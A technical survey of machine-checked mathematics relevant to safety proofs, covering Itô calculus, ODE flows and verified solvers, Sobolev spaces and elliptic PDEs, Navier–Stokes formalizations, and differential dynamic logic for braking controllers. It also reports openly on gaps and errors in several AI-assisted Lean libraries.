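*A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (Coelho, June 2026) presented what Coelho believed to be the first formal construction of the Itô integral, and the first formal proof of Itô's formula, in any proof assistant. The formalization has roughly 7,900 lines of Lean in 26 modules, with about 250 theorems and lemmas, and builds on Mathlib and the Brownian motion package.

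Coelho starts with step processes, which keep a fixed value over each of finitely many intervals. An observer must know each value by the start of its interval. The integral is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the change in B over its interval. The mean square of this sum equals the mean of the time integral of the squared process. Step processes that are close together therefore have integrals that are close together, so the definition extends to every process that step processes can approximate.

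This first version required f to have three derivatives, all bounded, which rules out even x², and Coelho proved that case separately. By November his finance library had Itô's formula for every function with two continuous derivatives. It also had a theorem for identifying Brownian motion from two martingale conditions, and a form of Girsanov's theorem, which describes how a change of probabilities adds a drift to the path.

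The whole library has about 158,000 lines and 804 catalogued results, up from 52,000 lines and 330 results in an earlier version of the paper. Coelho wrote it with an AI coding assistant. He classes 766 of the results as fully proved, 18 as restatements of results from Mathlib or the Brownian motion package, and 20 as "reduced cores", which prove less than their names suggest. In 11 of these, the textbook conclusion is already among the assumptions. This list of weak points is unusually helpful, and several of them are in the theory that a safety proof would need.

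### Stochastic differential equations

An engineer could describe a car in gusty wind with a stochastic differential equation,

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dB,

where b gives the average motion and σ the strength of the noise. As of November 2026, Coelho's library proves that the equation has exactly one solution over any length of time if b and σ are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at no more than a limited rate as X changes.

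This is an advance, but it is not yet enough for a safety proof. For long periods, the theorem does not distinguish between solutions that differ only on a set of times and outcomes of total measure zero. A car might touch an obstacle for a single instant, which has measure zero, so such a solution doesn't determine whether the car ever touches the obstacle. A safety proof would need a version of the solution with continuous paths.

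Coelho provides actual paths only for periods T short enough that T·L_b + √T·L_σ < 1, where L_b and L_σ are the limits on how fast b and σ change. For example, if time is in seconds, L_b is 1 and L_σ is ½, T must be below about 0.61. Mathematicians have proved on paper that continuous paths exist for any period under the same conditions on b and σ, so the restriction on T comes from the formalization.

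### Other processes in continuous time

Many random systems stay in one state for a random time and then jump, like a machine that works until a part fails. Hölzl's Isabelle theories include such continuous-time Markov chains, but Lean has less material on jump processes. Coelho's Lean library treats processes that combine Brownian motion with jumps, but it assumes they exist and constructs only those without jumps. Its reduced cores even include the distribution of the waiting time until the first event of a Poisson process, the simplest model of random arrivals.

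Other Lean projects make similar assumptions. *Iterated Graph Systems (I)* (2026) studies how random walks on networks approach a continuous process in the limit. Harmonic's Aristotle wrote the Lean proofs, but the formalization assumes both the link between the limiting space and its Markov process and the theorem that the walks converge, so Lean checked only what follows from these assumptions. StochBench is a set of 450 graduate problems on stochastic processes in Lean. Coelho reports that 336 of them include properties as hypotheses because the necessary theory was not available.

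Some of this theory may be avoidable. In *A Hoare Logic for Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes*, Imada and Hsu (2026) describe a continuous process as an ordinary program that advances in small time steps. They identify a broad class of properties that remain true as the steps shrink to zero, and use them to verify ten processes, including variants of Brownian motion and one that mixes continuous motion with discrete changes. Using such a result in a Lean proof would still require formalizing that limit.

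### Long-run behavior

Safety claims about averages over years, such as how often a machine fails, depend on whether a chain settles into a stable pattern. In the weather example, the share p of good days must satisfy p = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p), so p = 2/3. The forecast's distance from 2/3 is multiplied by 0.4 each day, whatever the starting weather.

Lean users have proved this kind of convergence for finitely many states in separate projects. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) proved it with the Perron–Frobenius theorem on nonnegative matrices, because Mathlib had no such convergence theory. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* instead showed that each step brings distributions closer together. Yet in November 2026 Coelho's library still listed five basic Markov chain theorems as reduced cores, including the uniqueness of the stable distribution and convergence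 to it.

The finite theory does not carry over directly to the car's distance and speed, which can take infinitely many values. It requires that the chain can get from every state to every other, but when states are real numbers, the chance of hitting any particular one is usually zero. *A Direct Route to Markov Chain Convergence via Asymptotic Equivalence* (2026) proves convergence on paper for general state spaces, assuming that the chain's transitions have a probability density. Neither Coelho's library nor the two projects on finite chains include a Lean version of this general theorem.

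## Ordinary differential equations and dynamical systems

An ordinary differential equation gives the rate at which a system's state changes, without the random noise of a stochastic one. If the car brakes at a constant 5 meters per second squared, its position x and speed v satisfy

x′ = v, v′ = −5.

The equation and a starting state, say x = 0 and v = 10, form an initial value problem. Here the solution is v = 10 − 5t and x = 10t − 2.5t², so the car stops after 2 seconds and 10 meters.

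When a neural network chooses the brake force, nobody can write down a formula like that, so the proof has to work from the equation itself. It must first show that the equation has exactly one solution, which isn't always true. Both y = 0 and y = t² solve y′ = 2√|y| with y(0) = 0 from time 0 on. The equation y′ = y² with y(0) = 1 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1, so no solution lasts for 2 seconds.

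### Existence and uniqueness

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem excludes both problems, at least for a while. Let f(t, x) be the rate of change in state x at time t. Take an interval of times around the starting time t₀, and a ball of radius a around the starting state x₀. The theorem has four conditions:

- f is Lipschitz in x on the ball, so that |f(t, x) − f(t, y)| ≤ K|x − y| for some constant K.
- f is continuous in t.
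- The size of f is at most L on the ball.
- L·|t − t₀| ≤ a for every time t in the interval.

Then the problem has exactly one solution on the interval. The last condition keeps the path inside the ball, because a path with speed at most L can't travel further than a in that time. The square-root equation fails the Lipschitz condition because √y is infinitely steep at 0. For y′ = y² the conditions hold, but L is (1 + a)², so the guaranteed time is a/(1 + a)². This is at most a quarter of a second, although the actual solution lasts for one second.

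The existence proof starts with any guess at the path, puts it into f and integrates to get a new guess. For x′ = x with x(0) = 1, the constant guess 1 leads to 1 + t, then to 1 + t + t²/2, and so on towards eᵗ. Repeating the procedure enough times brings any two guesses closer together. The Banach fixed-point theorem, which was already in Mathlib, then gives a path that the procedure leaves unchanged, and this path is the solution.

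*Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (Yin and Kudryashov, 2026) describes a slightly stronger version. It replaces a with a − r in the last condition and gives a solution from every starting state within r of x₀, all on the same time interval. Together these solutions form a local flow, a function that takes a starting state and a time and returns the state at that time. The claim about the car covers a range of starting speeds and distances, so it needs flows.

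Their version also works in infinite-dimensional spaces and on manifolds, such as the set of all orientations of a drone. They believe it is the first formal proof for manifolds in any proof assistant. But the generality makes the theory harder for beginners to use. In *Differential equations recommendation*, a thread Dvořák (2026) started, Kevin Buzzard recalls wanting to solve y″ = −y in Lean in 2017, because first-year students learn it. Others told him that one-variable calculus should wait for the general theory. Mathlib now has that theory, but he still isn't sure he would understand how to solve the equation with it.

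In the May 11 talk *Towards the formalisation of PDEs in analysis*, Rothgang (2026) listed existence, uniqueness and Grönwall's inequality as part of Mathlib. Global existence (solutions for all time under suitable conditions) and smooth dependence (the theorem that the later state is a differentiable function of the starting state) were in progress. A day later, in *ODE to Joy*, Yin (2026) presented code for a local version of smooth dependence and explained that the rest needs linear differential equations, which were still on Mathlib's list of missing undergraduate topics in January. Yin's wish list also included higher-order equations, although a user can often avoid them by treating position and speed as a pair, as in the car's equations above.

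Rothgang also named two larger gaps, the study of particular equations and numerical methods. By October, separate Lean projects had started on both.

### How far a model can drift

A world model is never exact. Suppose the model's rate of change is f(t, x), and the real system's rate differs from it by at most ε at every moment. If the real path and the model's path start at most δ apart, and f is Lipschitz with constant K > 0 wherever they go, Grönwall's inequality limits the gap between them at time t to

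δ·e^(Kt) + (ε/K)·(e^(Kt) − 1).

With δ and ε both zero the gap is zero, and this is how Mathlib proves uniqueness.

Suppose K is 1 per second, the model's error is 0.001 meters per second and the two paths start at the same point. The bound is then about 0.0017 meters after 1 second, 0.15 meters after 5 seconds and 22 meters after 10 seconds. A bound of 22 meters can't show that a car will stop a meter short of an obstacle. Making the model ten times as accurate hardly helps, because the bound then reaches 22 meters only 2.3 seconds later.

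For some systems the bound is exact. If x′ = x, a constant error of 0.001 does grow to 22. The equation x′ = −x has the same K, but the gap never exceeds 0.001 because the motion pulls the paths together. Grönwall's inequality uses only how strongly the rate depends on the state, not whether that dependence drives paths apart. Most well-designed controllers pull paths together, so engineers prefer tools that take this into account, such as Lyapunov functions.

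The inequality is much more useful over short times. If a sensor measures the car's position to within a centimeter every tenth of a second, the bound resets at each reading and stays near 1.1 centimeters. Stability proofs also use the inequality. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) includes the bound for the case without model error, δ·e^(Kt), for use in later stability results about an engineering problem.

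### Enclosing every path in Isabelle

Isabelle has had this theory for much longer, and its users have since applied it to computation. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) describes flows that depend smoothly on the starting state. It also describes a program that computes regions guaranteed to contain every path from a given set of starting states. Immler proved in Isabelle that the program's method is correct.

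A simplified version of such a program might start with x′ = −x, an initial value anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and a time step of 0.1.

1. Write the starting set as 1 + 0.1e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1.
2. Find a rough region that contains the paths for the whole step. Here x falls but stays positive, so 0 to 1.1 will do.
3. Take an approximate step by following the initial rate of change. This gives x − 0.1x = 0.9 + 0.09e, which lies between 0.81 and 0.99.
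4. Add everything the approximation could have missed. By Taylor's theorem, the error is 0.1²/2 times the second derivative of the path at some moment in the step. For this equation the second derivative is x itself, so the error is between 0 and 0.0055.
5. The new region runs from 0.81 to 0.9955. Start the next step from there.

The exact values lie between 0.8144 and 0.9953, so the region is correct and only slightly too large.

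The symbol e shows that x and 0.1x depend on the same unknown. A program that stored only the limits 0.9 and 1.1 would lose this connection and subtract a number between 0.09 and 0.11 from one between 0.9 and 1.1. The result, 0.79 to 1.01, is wider than the starting set, although the real paths move closer together. Over many steps the region would grow until it was useless. Immler's solver therefore keeps symbols like e throughout the calculation, a method called affine arithmetic. Products of unknowns and rounding errors each add a new symbol, so the solver merges the least important ones from time to time. It also uses a Runge–Kutta method, which is more accurate than the step above, and splits regions that become too large.

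Immler proved that any region the solver returns contains all the paths it should. The solver may fail to finish, or may return a region too large to be useful, but neither would make a proof wrong.

### The Lorenz attractor

Immler tested the solver on the Lorenz equations, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simple model of the atmosphere. Lorenz noticed that tiny changes in the starting state led to completely different behavior later. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) proved that the equations have a strange attractor, a complicated set that paths approach without ever settling down. The proof depended on a C++ program in which Tucker found bugs.

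Both proofs use the points where paths cross a horizontal plane. Immler covered half of a region on that plane with 400 small rectangles, and the other half followed by symmetry. The solver followed all the paths from each rectangle until they came back to the plane, and checked that they landed inside the region. Paths that start in the region therefore keep returning to it, so a finite computation proves a property for all future time. A safety proof could use the same argument. The solver also tracked the derivative of the flow to show that nearby paths separate. The whole computation took 132 hours of processor time, or six and a half hours on 22 cores.

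Some paths never return because they approach the origin without ever reaching it. Paths that pass close to the origin are also hard to follow in small steps. Tucker dealt with a small cube around the origin by hand, which took up more than half of his thesis, and Immler assumed Tucker's bounds there without proving them. Immler also left the last part of the argument, which derives chaos from the numerical results, for future work. In Gross's thread *Moderately big results formalized in other proof assistants* (2024), Buzzard described this work as a formal proof that the attractor is chaotic, which slightly overstates the result. Still, less than a tenth of Immler's code is specific to the Lorenz equations, and an engineer could use the rest for other systems.

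### What Lean can do now

In the same thread, Buzzard gave a reason Lean had nothing like this. He said Lean's users had shown very little enthusiasm for proofs that rely on large computations, though he softened the remark when Floris van Doorn pointed to an exception. Mathlib's definitions are another obstacle. Even the integration step in Yin and Kudryashov's existence proof is a noncomputable definition, so nobody can run it to get numbers.

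The new Lean projects avoid this by letting an outside program find an approximate solution, which Lean then checks. The idea is easiest to see for x² = 2. Newton's method suggests replacing a guess x by

T(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.6,

where 2.6 is the slope of x² at the rough guess 1.3. T sends every number between 1.15 and 1.45 to one between 1.41 and 1.42, and it shrinks distances to less than an eighth. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, exactly one number in that range satisfies T(x) = x, and T(x) = x only if x² = 2. A few inequalities about ordinary fractions have proved that an exact solution exists close to the guess.

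For a differential equation, the unknown is a function, which the projects write as a power series. The guess is a finite list of coefficients, and the proof must also bound the infinitely many coefficients that the guess leaves out. Mehta (2026), in *Verified Numerics to Solve Differential Equations*, used this method on f′ = f(1 − f) with f(0) = 0.5. The Lean proof shows that a particular polynomial stays within 0.0143 of the true solution from −2.5 to 2.5. This was only an exercise, because the equation has a known exact solution. The first version of the proof took hours to compile, but by May compiling took two minutes.

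*A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro, 2026) went further in October. It handles any system whose rates of change are polynomials with rational coefficients, if someone can supply a good enough approximation. For the Lorenz system starting at (1, 0, 0), they proved that a solution exists at all times within 0.15 of the start, and that it lies close to a series with 31 computed coefficients for each variable. Compiled code checked some of the arithmetic, so the theorem depends on seven axioms beyond Lean's usual three, one for each check. Immler's computation also relies on compiled code.

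This is an advance on the position in May, but it doesn't replace Immler's solver. Both Lean examples follow a single starting state for a short time. But the car could start from many states, and even a calculation that starts from a single point has to continue from a region after one step. Lean's users could probably extend the method to regions, though the October project had not done so.

### Recurrence, averages and reachable states

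Mathlib also has theorems about general dynamical systems, mostly from pure mathematics. Poincaré's recurrence theorem covers motion that preserves a finite measure, such as volume in a bounded state space. Under such motion, almost every state in a given set returns to that set infinitely often. Von Neumann's mean ergodic theorem shows that certain time averages converge as the time span grows.

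These theorems are of little use for the car. Brakes bring many different speeds to zero, so the motion doesn't preserve volume and the recurrence theorem doesn't apply. Where the theorem does apply, it doesn't limit how long the return takes. Averages over time can hide a serious event, because a robot arm that hits somebody for a tenth of a second each day is safe almost all of the time.

Engineers mostly need to know which states a system can reach in a given time. Suppose the car starts at between 10 and 10.5 meters per second and always brakes at between 5 and 6 meters per second squared. The stopping distance at a constant braking rate b is v²/2b, so the car stops after between 8.3 and 11.03 meters and can't hit an obstacle 12 meters away. When a network sets the braking rate from moment to moment and can release the brake, the bound has to come from an enclosure like the ones Immler's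 solver computes. That solver is in Isabelle, but Coelho's stochastic calculus, which an engineer would use for the gusts of wind, is in Lean.

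## Partial differential equations and Sobolev spaces

A car's brakes turn motion into heat, and very hot brakes grip less well. A safety proof for a long descent may therefore need the temperature of the brake disc, which varies from point to point as well as from moment to moment. Two numbers, position and speed, describe the car's motion, but no finite list of numbers describes the disc's temperature exactly. The unknown is a function u(t, x) of time t and place x, and the equation for it relates its rates of change in time to those in space. Equations of this kind are partial differential equations, or PDEs. For a disc of uniform material with no heat source inside, it is the heat equation

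∂u/∂t = κΔu.

Here κ measures how fast heat spreads, and Δu, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of u in the three spatial directions. Describing fluids and electromagnetic fields also requires PDEs, because a fluid has a velocity at every point and an electromagnetic field has a strength at every point.

No general theory solves all PDEs, so mathematicians work on one family at a time. In his May 2026 talk, Rothgang recommended that Mathlib start with elliptic equations, which typically describe steady states, such as a temperature that has stopped changing.

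### Solutions with kinks

A two-meter rod is held at 0 degrees at its left end and 3 degrees at its right end, and its left half conducts heat half as well as its right half. In the steady state, heat flows at the same rate through every point, so the temperature rises twice as steeply in the left half, from 0 to 2 degrees, as in the right half, where it rises from 2 to 3.

If a is the conductivity (1 on the left, 2 on the right) and f is the heat source (here 0), the steady equation for the temperature u is −(a·u′)′ = f. But u has a kink at the joint, so u′ doesn't exist there and u doesn't solve the equation in the ordinary sense.

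The usual remedy is to multiply the equation by a test function φ, which is smooth and zero near the ends of the rod, and to integrate by parts:

∫ a u′ φ′ dx = ∫ f φ dx.

A function u is a weak solution if this equation holds for every test function φ. On the rod, a·u′ is 2 on both sides of the joint, so the left side of the equation is 2∫φ′ dx = 0, as required. The joint itself doesn't matter because a single point adds nothing to an integral.

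The derivative in this formula also has to allow for kinks. On a region Ω, a function g is the weak derivative of f in the i-th direction if

∫ f ∂ᵢφ dx = −∫ g φ dx

for every test function φ on Ω. Where f has a continuous ordinary derivative, g equals it. The rod's temperature has a weak derivative, which is 2 on the left and 1 on the right. A function that jumps has none. Away from the jump g would have to be zero, which makes the right side zero for every φ, but the left side isn't.

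The Sobolev space W^{k,p}(Ω) consists of the functions in L^p(Ω) whose weak derivatives up to order k exist and are also in L^p(Ω). A function is in L^p(Ω) if the p-th power of its absolute value has a finite integral over Ω. The rod's temperature is in W^{1,2} but not in W^{2,2}, because its first derivative jumps.

As a rule of thumb, Rothgang counts a function in W^{k,p} in n dimensions as having k − n/p continuous derivatives. In three dimensions with k = p = 2, this gives ½, which is enough to make the function continuous. Mathematicians often look for a weak solution first, because weak solutions are easier to find, and then use regularity theory to prove that it is smoother than a weak solution has to be.

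A distribution is a rule that assigns a number to each test function, linearly and continuously. Every locally integrable function f gives such a rule, φ ↦ ∫ f φ dx, but no function gives the rule φ ↦ φ(0), which physicists use to model heat released at a single point. Every distribution has a derivative, which is again a distribution. W^{k,p} consists of the L^p functions whose derivatives up to order k, taken as distributions, come from L^p functions.

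### Two designs, and what Mathlib holds

The Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves, gives another way to define Sobolev spaces. Taking a derivative multiplies the wave with frequency ξ by a factor proportional to ξ. So a function on all of space has k weak derivatives in L² exactly when its transform is still in L² after multiplication by (1 + |ξ|²)^{k/2}. This definition also makes sense when k is a fraction. Moritz Doll used it in 2025 to formalize Sobolev spaces in Lean.

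On the whole space, the two designs give the same spaces for whole-number k and any p strictly between 1 and infinity. On a smaller region, they can differ if the boundary is too rough. An equation for the temperature of a brake disc needs weak derivatives on the disc alone, which Doll's spaces don't provide.

In May 2026 Mathlib had no file on PDEs. According to a slide by Rothgang, it had no techniques for any type of PDE, though he thought it was possibly not far off. It had derivatives, integrals, distributions and the Sobolev inequality, which bounds the size of a function by the size of its derivative. Rothgang thought the differential calculus was probably enough to state a PDE. He was working with Filippo Nuccio and Floris van Doorn to add Sobolev spaces on regions. About 400 lines were in Mathlib and 1,200 were in progress, but the spaces themselves were not yet available. Rothgang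 attributed the delay to a shortage of experts and saw no fundamental technical obstacle.

Little seemed to have changed by September. *Formalising linear elliptic PDE theory in Lean 4* (Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, 2026) describes Doll's spaces as the ones available in Mathlib. This description may be a few months out of date, because the work was built on Lean 4.31 when others were already using 4.34.

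### Functions without values

The definition of L^p is simple but has caused trouble. Two functions that differ only at a single point have the same integrals, so their L^p distance is zero. Mathlib therefore treats functions that agree almost everywhere as one object. Such an object has no definite value at any particular point, and even (f + g)(x) = f(x) + g(x) holds only for almost every x.

On paper, mathematicians move freely between a function and the corresponding L^p object. In Lean, every such move requires a long chain of checks that the types fit together. Armstrong and Kempe (2026), in *Formalization of De Giorgi-Nash-Moser theory in Lean*, found that these checks could exceed Lean's resource limits, so they proved the necessary convergence results using plain functions instead. After its experience with Carleson's theorem, Rothgang's group also prefers to work with a plain function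 and a separate statement that the function belongs to the Sobolev space.

Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens began with the L^p objects. An element of their space W^{1,2} is a list of L² objects, one for the function and one for each of its partial derivatives. Requiring these to be the derivatives makes the space an orthogonal complement, so it is automatically complete and Mathlib's general theorems about such spaces apply. This works well for proving that solutions exist. Smoothness, however, depends on values at points, so to prove it they switched to plain functions and showed that their two ways of stating the equation agree.

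Rothgang also describes a problem with default values. Lean functions must always return a value, so Mathlib defines the derivative of a function to be 0 where it doesn't exist. If a library defined the Sobolev norm of f as the norm of f plus the norm of its weak derivative, a function with a jump would have a finite Sobolev norm, because its missing weak derivative would count as 0. The function would then wrongly appear to belong to the Sobolev space.

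### Continuity in rough materials

Armstrong and Kempe's project, from April 2026, was to their knowledge the first machine-checked proof of a major theorem in modern PDE theory. It concerns the equation

−∇·(a∇u) = 0,

which describes steady heat flow in a material whose conductivity a may vary in any measurable way from point to point, as long as it stays between two positive limits. In the 1950s Ennio De Giorgi and John Nash proved independently that every weak solution is nevertheless continuous inside the region. Jürgen Moser later proved a Harnack inequality. If the lower limit on a is 1, the upper limit is Λ, and u is positive on a ball, then on the ball with half the radius

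max u ≤ exp(C√Λ) · min u,

where C depends only on the dimension. (Strictly, the maximum and minimum ignore sets of measure zero.) A block made of many materials therefore can't have an arbitrarily hot spot next to a cold one deep inside, however many joints it has.

The proof first shows that u is bounded. It uses a rising series of temperature levels and a series of shrinking balls, and Yₙ measures how far u exceeds the n-th level on the n-th ball. The equation leads to

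Yₙ₊₁ ≤ C·Bⁿ·Yₙ^(1+α)

for some constants C, B and α, where α is positive. With C = 1, B = 2 and α = 1, a starting value of ¼ leads to at most 1/16, then 1/128, then 1/4096. The excess shrinks to nothing, so u stays below the limit of the levels almost everywhere. With a starting value of 1 the bounds grow instead, so the argument also needs a small enough start.

A textbook gets this recurrence by using the part of u above a given level, multiplied by a smooth cutoff, as the test function. To do the same in Lean, Armstrong and Kempe first had to prove that the part of a Sobolev function above a level is still a Sobolev function. Mathlib's Sobolev inequality is about functions on all of space, so they also had to extend functions beyond a ball by reflecting them across the ball's boundary and fading them out. This extension is one of the longest parts of their supporting code.

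The resulting Sobolev library has about 20,000 lines. Armstrong and Kempe believe it is the first in any proof assistant to define Sobolev spaces on bounded regions through weak derivatives. Much of it is not specific to this theorem, so others could reuse it. Each constant is an explicit arithmetic expression, so an engineer could in principle calculate the bound, though it might be far too large to be useful.

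Language models did much of the formalization under close supervision from Armstrong and Kempe, who wrote detailed proof plans and stepped in when the work stalled. The year before, Doll had written that it was not yet possible to formalize non-trivial results about solutions of PDEs.

### Existence of steady solutions

The De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theorems describe solutions but don't show that there are any. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens formalized existence for a larger family of equations,

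−∇·(a∇u) + b·∇u + cu = f,

where the new terms can represent heat carried along by a flow and heat lost along the way. They solve the Dirichlet problem, in which u has to be zero on the boundary.

The simplest case has b = 0 and c ≥ 0, and the conductivity is at least λ. The argument has three steps:

1. Multiply the equation by a test function v and integrate by parts. The left side becomes an expression B[u, v], and a weak solution is a u with B[u, v] = ∫ f v dx for every v. Setting v = u shows that B[u, u] ≥ λ∫|∇u|² dx.
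2. A function that is zero on the boundary can't be large without being steep somewhere. The Poincaré inequality makes this precise as ∫u² dx ≤ C∫|∇u|² dx. For a cube with sides of length L in n dimensions, C = L²/2n will do.
3. Together these show that B[u, u] is at least λ/(1 + C) times the squared size of u, where the size includes the gradient. By the Lax–Milgram theorem there is then exactly one weak solution, and its size is at most (1 + C)/λ times that of f.

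For a three-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, C is 1/6, so with λ = 1 the solution is at most 7/6 times as large as the source. The conductivity only has to be measurable and bounded, so the result covers materials with joints, such as the rod.

By the Fredholm alternative, for general b and c, either the equation with f = 0 has a nonzero solution or there is exactly one solution for every f. The library also contains proofs that the solution is smooth inside the region if a, b, c and f are. It includes maximum principles, which imply, for instance, that the highest steady temperature in a body without internal heat sources occurs on the surface. An engineer could use this to bound the temperature inside a part by measuring only its surface.

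Soto Franco did the formalization by directing Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, which searched Mathlib, split up the theorems and attempted the proofs. He and Marshall-Stevens chose the theorems and the approach to each proof. They list three decisions that the models did not reach independently, including the decision to prove the Poincaré inequality on a box instead of a ball.

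They also report a serious mistake in an early version. The smoothness estimates should have had the form "there is a constant C such that, for every f and u, u is at most C times such-and-such", but every one of them had the form "for every f and u there is a constant C". If C can depend on the solution, it can be as large as necessary, and the estimate has no content. Lean accepted these estimates and their proofs, and the mistake was found only in review.

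Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens have so far prepared only two elementary inequalities for Mathlib. The rest of their library depends on a Sobolev layer that they built independently of Armstrong and Kempe's. They name Harnack's inequality as the result furthest from their library, although Armstrong and Kempe had proved a version of it in Lean five months earlier. Because the two layers were built separately, someone would have to show that their definitions agree before using that proof in the other library.

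### The Navier–Stokes equations

The best-known PDE theorem in Lean is about fluids. For an incompressible fluid with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and an outside force f, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, ∇·u = 0.

The first is Newton's second law for each small piece of fluid, and the second keeps the volume of each piece constant. Engineers and scientists use the equations to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow.

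In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about them. A and B are that, without an outside force, smooth solutions always exist for all time. The other two are that solutions can break down:

- **Statement C:** For every positive viscosity, there are a smooth initial velocity and a smooth force on all of three-dimensional space for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts for all time. The initial velocity and the force must also fade quickly at large distances.
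- **Statement D:** For every positive viscosity, there are a smooth initial velocity and a smooth force, both repeating periodically in space, for which no smooth periodic solution lasts for all time.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of both, found by a large group of AI agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. A real fluid can't do this, so the theorem shows a limit of the model. Anyone who uses these equations in a safety proof can't assume that a smooth force always produces a smooth flow. The theorem leaves open whether a smooth flow can break down without an outside force.

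A public model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote the Lean version in less than a day. According to the code repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean version covers C and D and a breakdown theorem for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Stating such a theorem correctly takes care. In January, Tomas Skrivan had written on the discussion forum Lean Zulip (2026) that he thought another Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong. He pointed out that it gave each solution a time T that was a real number, although the Clay problem is about all future time.

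Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean proof and found differences. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean theorems need m + 5. An estimate for the pressure also has a different bound and a different proof in Lean. They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, but argue that it doesn't verify the lemmas in the written proof.

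Someone who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas for another fluid problem has to check the Lean code, because the version proved there may be weaker. The code contains general tools, such as a version of the Sobolev inequality and estimates for the Riesz transforms, which help recover a fluid's pressure from its velocity. But the pressure estimate that Bastounis and colleagues examined is about cutoff functions specific to this proof, so an engineer would have to adapt it for other problems.

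Other Lean projects also deal with fluids that change over time. The Next Web reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published Lean proofs of breakdown for three related equations, including the Euler equations. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a uda-lab project by Tomoki Uda, proves that the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force have weak solutions for all time. It does not show that these solutions are smooth or unique. The proof approximates the fluid by finitely many patterns of motion, whose strengths obey ordinary differential equations, and then takes a limit.

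### Walls and surfaces

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem and Uda's are both about fluids without boundaries. The fluid either fills all of space or occupies a torus, where whatever leaves on one side comes back on the opposite side. Air around a wing and blood in an artery have boundaries, and much of what engineers want to know about happens there.

The brake disc has the same problem. It takes in heat where the pads rub and loses heat to the air at a rate that depends on its surface temperature. If k is the disc's conductivity, h describes how easily heat passes into the air and ∂u/∂n is the rate at which the temperature changes in the outward direction, the condition on the surface exposed to the air is

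−k ∂u/∂n = h(u − u_air).

In the weak form of the equation, this condition becomes an integral of the temperature over the surface. But a surface has zero volume, so an L^p function on the disc has no definite values there. Trace theorems solve this by giving Sobolev functions meaningful boundary values. Proving and using these theorems on a curved surface requires integration by parts with a boundary term.

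Mathlib has no such result, according to Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens. Their own theorems don't need one because the solution is zero on the boundary, so the extra term vanishes. The closest substitute they know of is a geometry library by Chow, Liao and Qin, which includes the divergence theorem for curved spaces with a boundary. However, that library's theorems expressing the boundary term as an ordinary surface integral assume the link between the two as a hypothesis.

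The formalization of smoothness up to the boundary is also unfinished. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens have proved several steps for a flat piece of boundary, but the main difficulty remains. They know of no formal version of the Schauder and Calderón–Zygmund theories, which give sharper estimates when the coefficients are smoother.

Rocq, another proof assistant, has had the Lax–Milgram theorem since 2017, and its users have also verified a program that solves a simple wave equation. In Lean, Rothgang thought in May that it would be easy to check the standard formula for heat spreading from a single point through infinite space. Modeling the brake disc takes much more than that formula, because the disc has a curved edge and its temperature changes throughout the descent. The two elliptic projects allow for edges but only cover steady states, while the fluid projects by OpenAI and Uda cover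 change over time but have no edges.

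## Hybrid systems, control and Lyapunov stability

A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions. For example, the computer that controls a car's brakes acts only at separate moments, and between those moments the car moves according to its differential equation. Elevators and autopilots are also hybrid systems.

A theorem about differential equations covers the motion between two decisions, but a safety claim has to cover any number of decisions. André Platzer and his colleagues developed a logic for such claims, differential dynamic logic, and a prover for it called KeYmaera X. (The name sounds like Chimaera, the hybrid animal of Greek mythology.)

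### Braking without solving the equation

Suppose the car is at position x with speed v, the obstacle is at m, and the brakes slow the car at a constant rate b. While the car brakes, x′ = v and v′ = −b. Now look at the quantity

E = x + v²/(2b).

The rate of change of E is v + 2v·(−b)/(2b) = v − v = 0, so E stays constant. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, x is never more than E. If E is at most m when braking starts, the car can't pass the obstacle. When the car stops, v is 0 and x equals E, so the bound is exact. At 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 meters per second squared, v²/(2b) is 400/10, so the car needs 40 meters to stop. If the computer takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 meters before it starts braking.

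This argument doesn't use the solution of the equation, so although the solution is easy to write down here, the argument also works when it isn't. If a neural network varies the braking rate d from moment to moment but never lets it fall below b, the rate of change of E is v − vd/b, which is zero or negative. E therefore never increases, and the car still stops in time. The argument doesn't need the regions that Immler's solver computes to enclose all the possible paths.

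The condition E ≤ m is a differential invariant, a condition that stays true during the motion because the rates of change never drive the system towards violating it. To prove one in KeYmaera X, a user shows that it holds at the start and then uses ordinary algebra to check an inequality between rates of change.

### Programs that contain motion

Differential dynamic logic describes the whole system as a hybrid program. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) lists the building blocks, which include assignments, tests, choices, repetition and differential equations. A car that decides at least every T seconds whether to keep its speed or brake could look like this:

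```
( ( (?(x + v·T + v²/(2b) ≤ m); a := 0) ∪ a := −b );
  t := 0;
  {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )*
```

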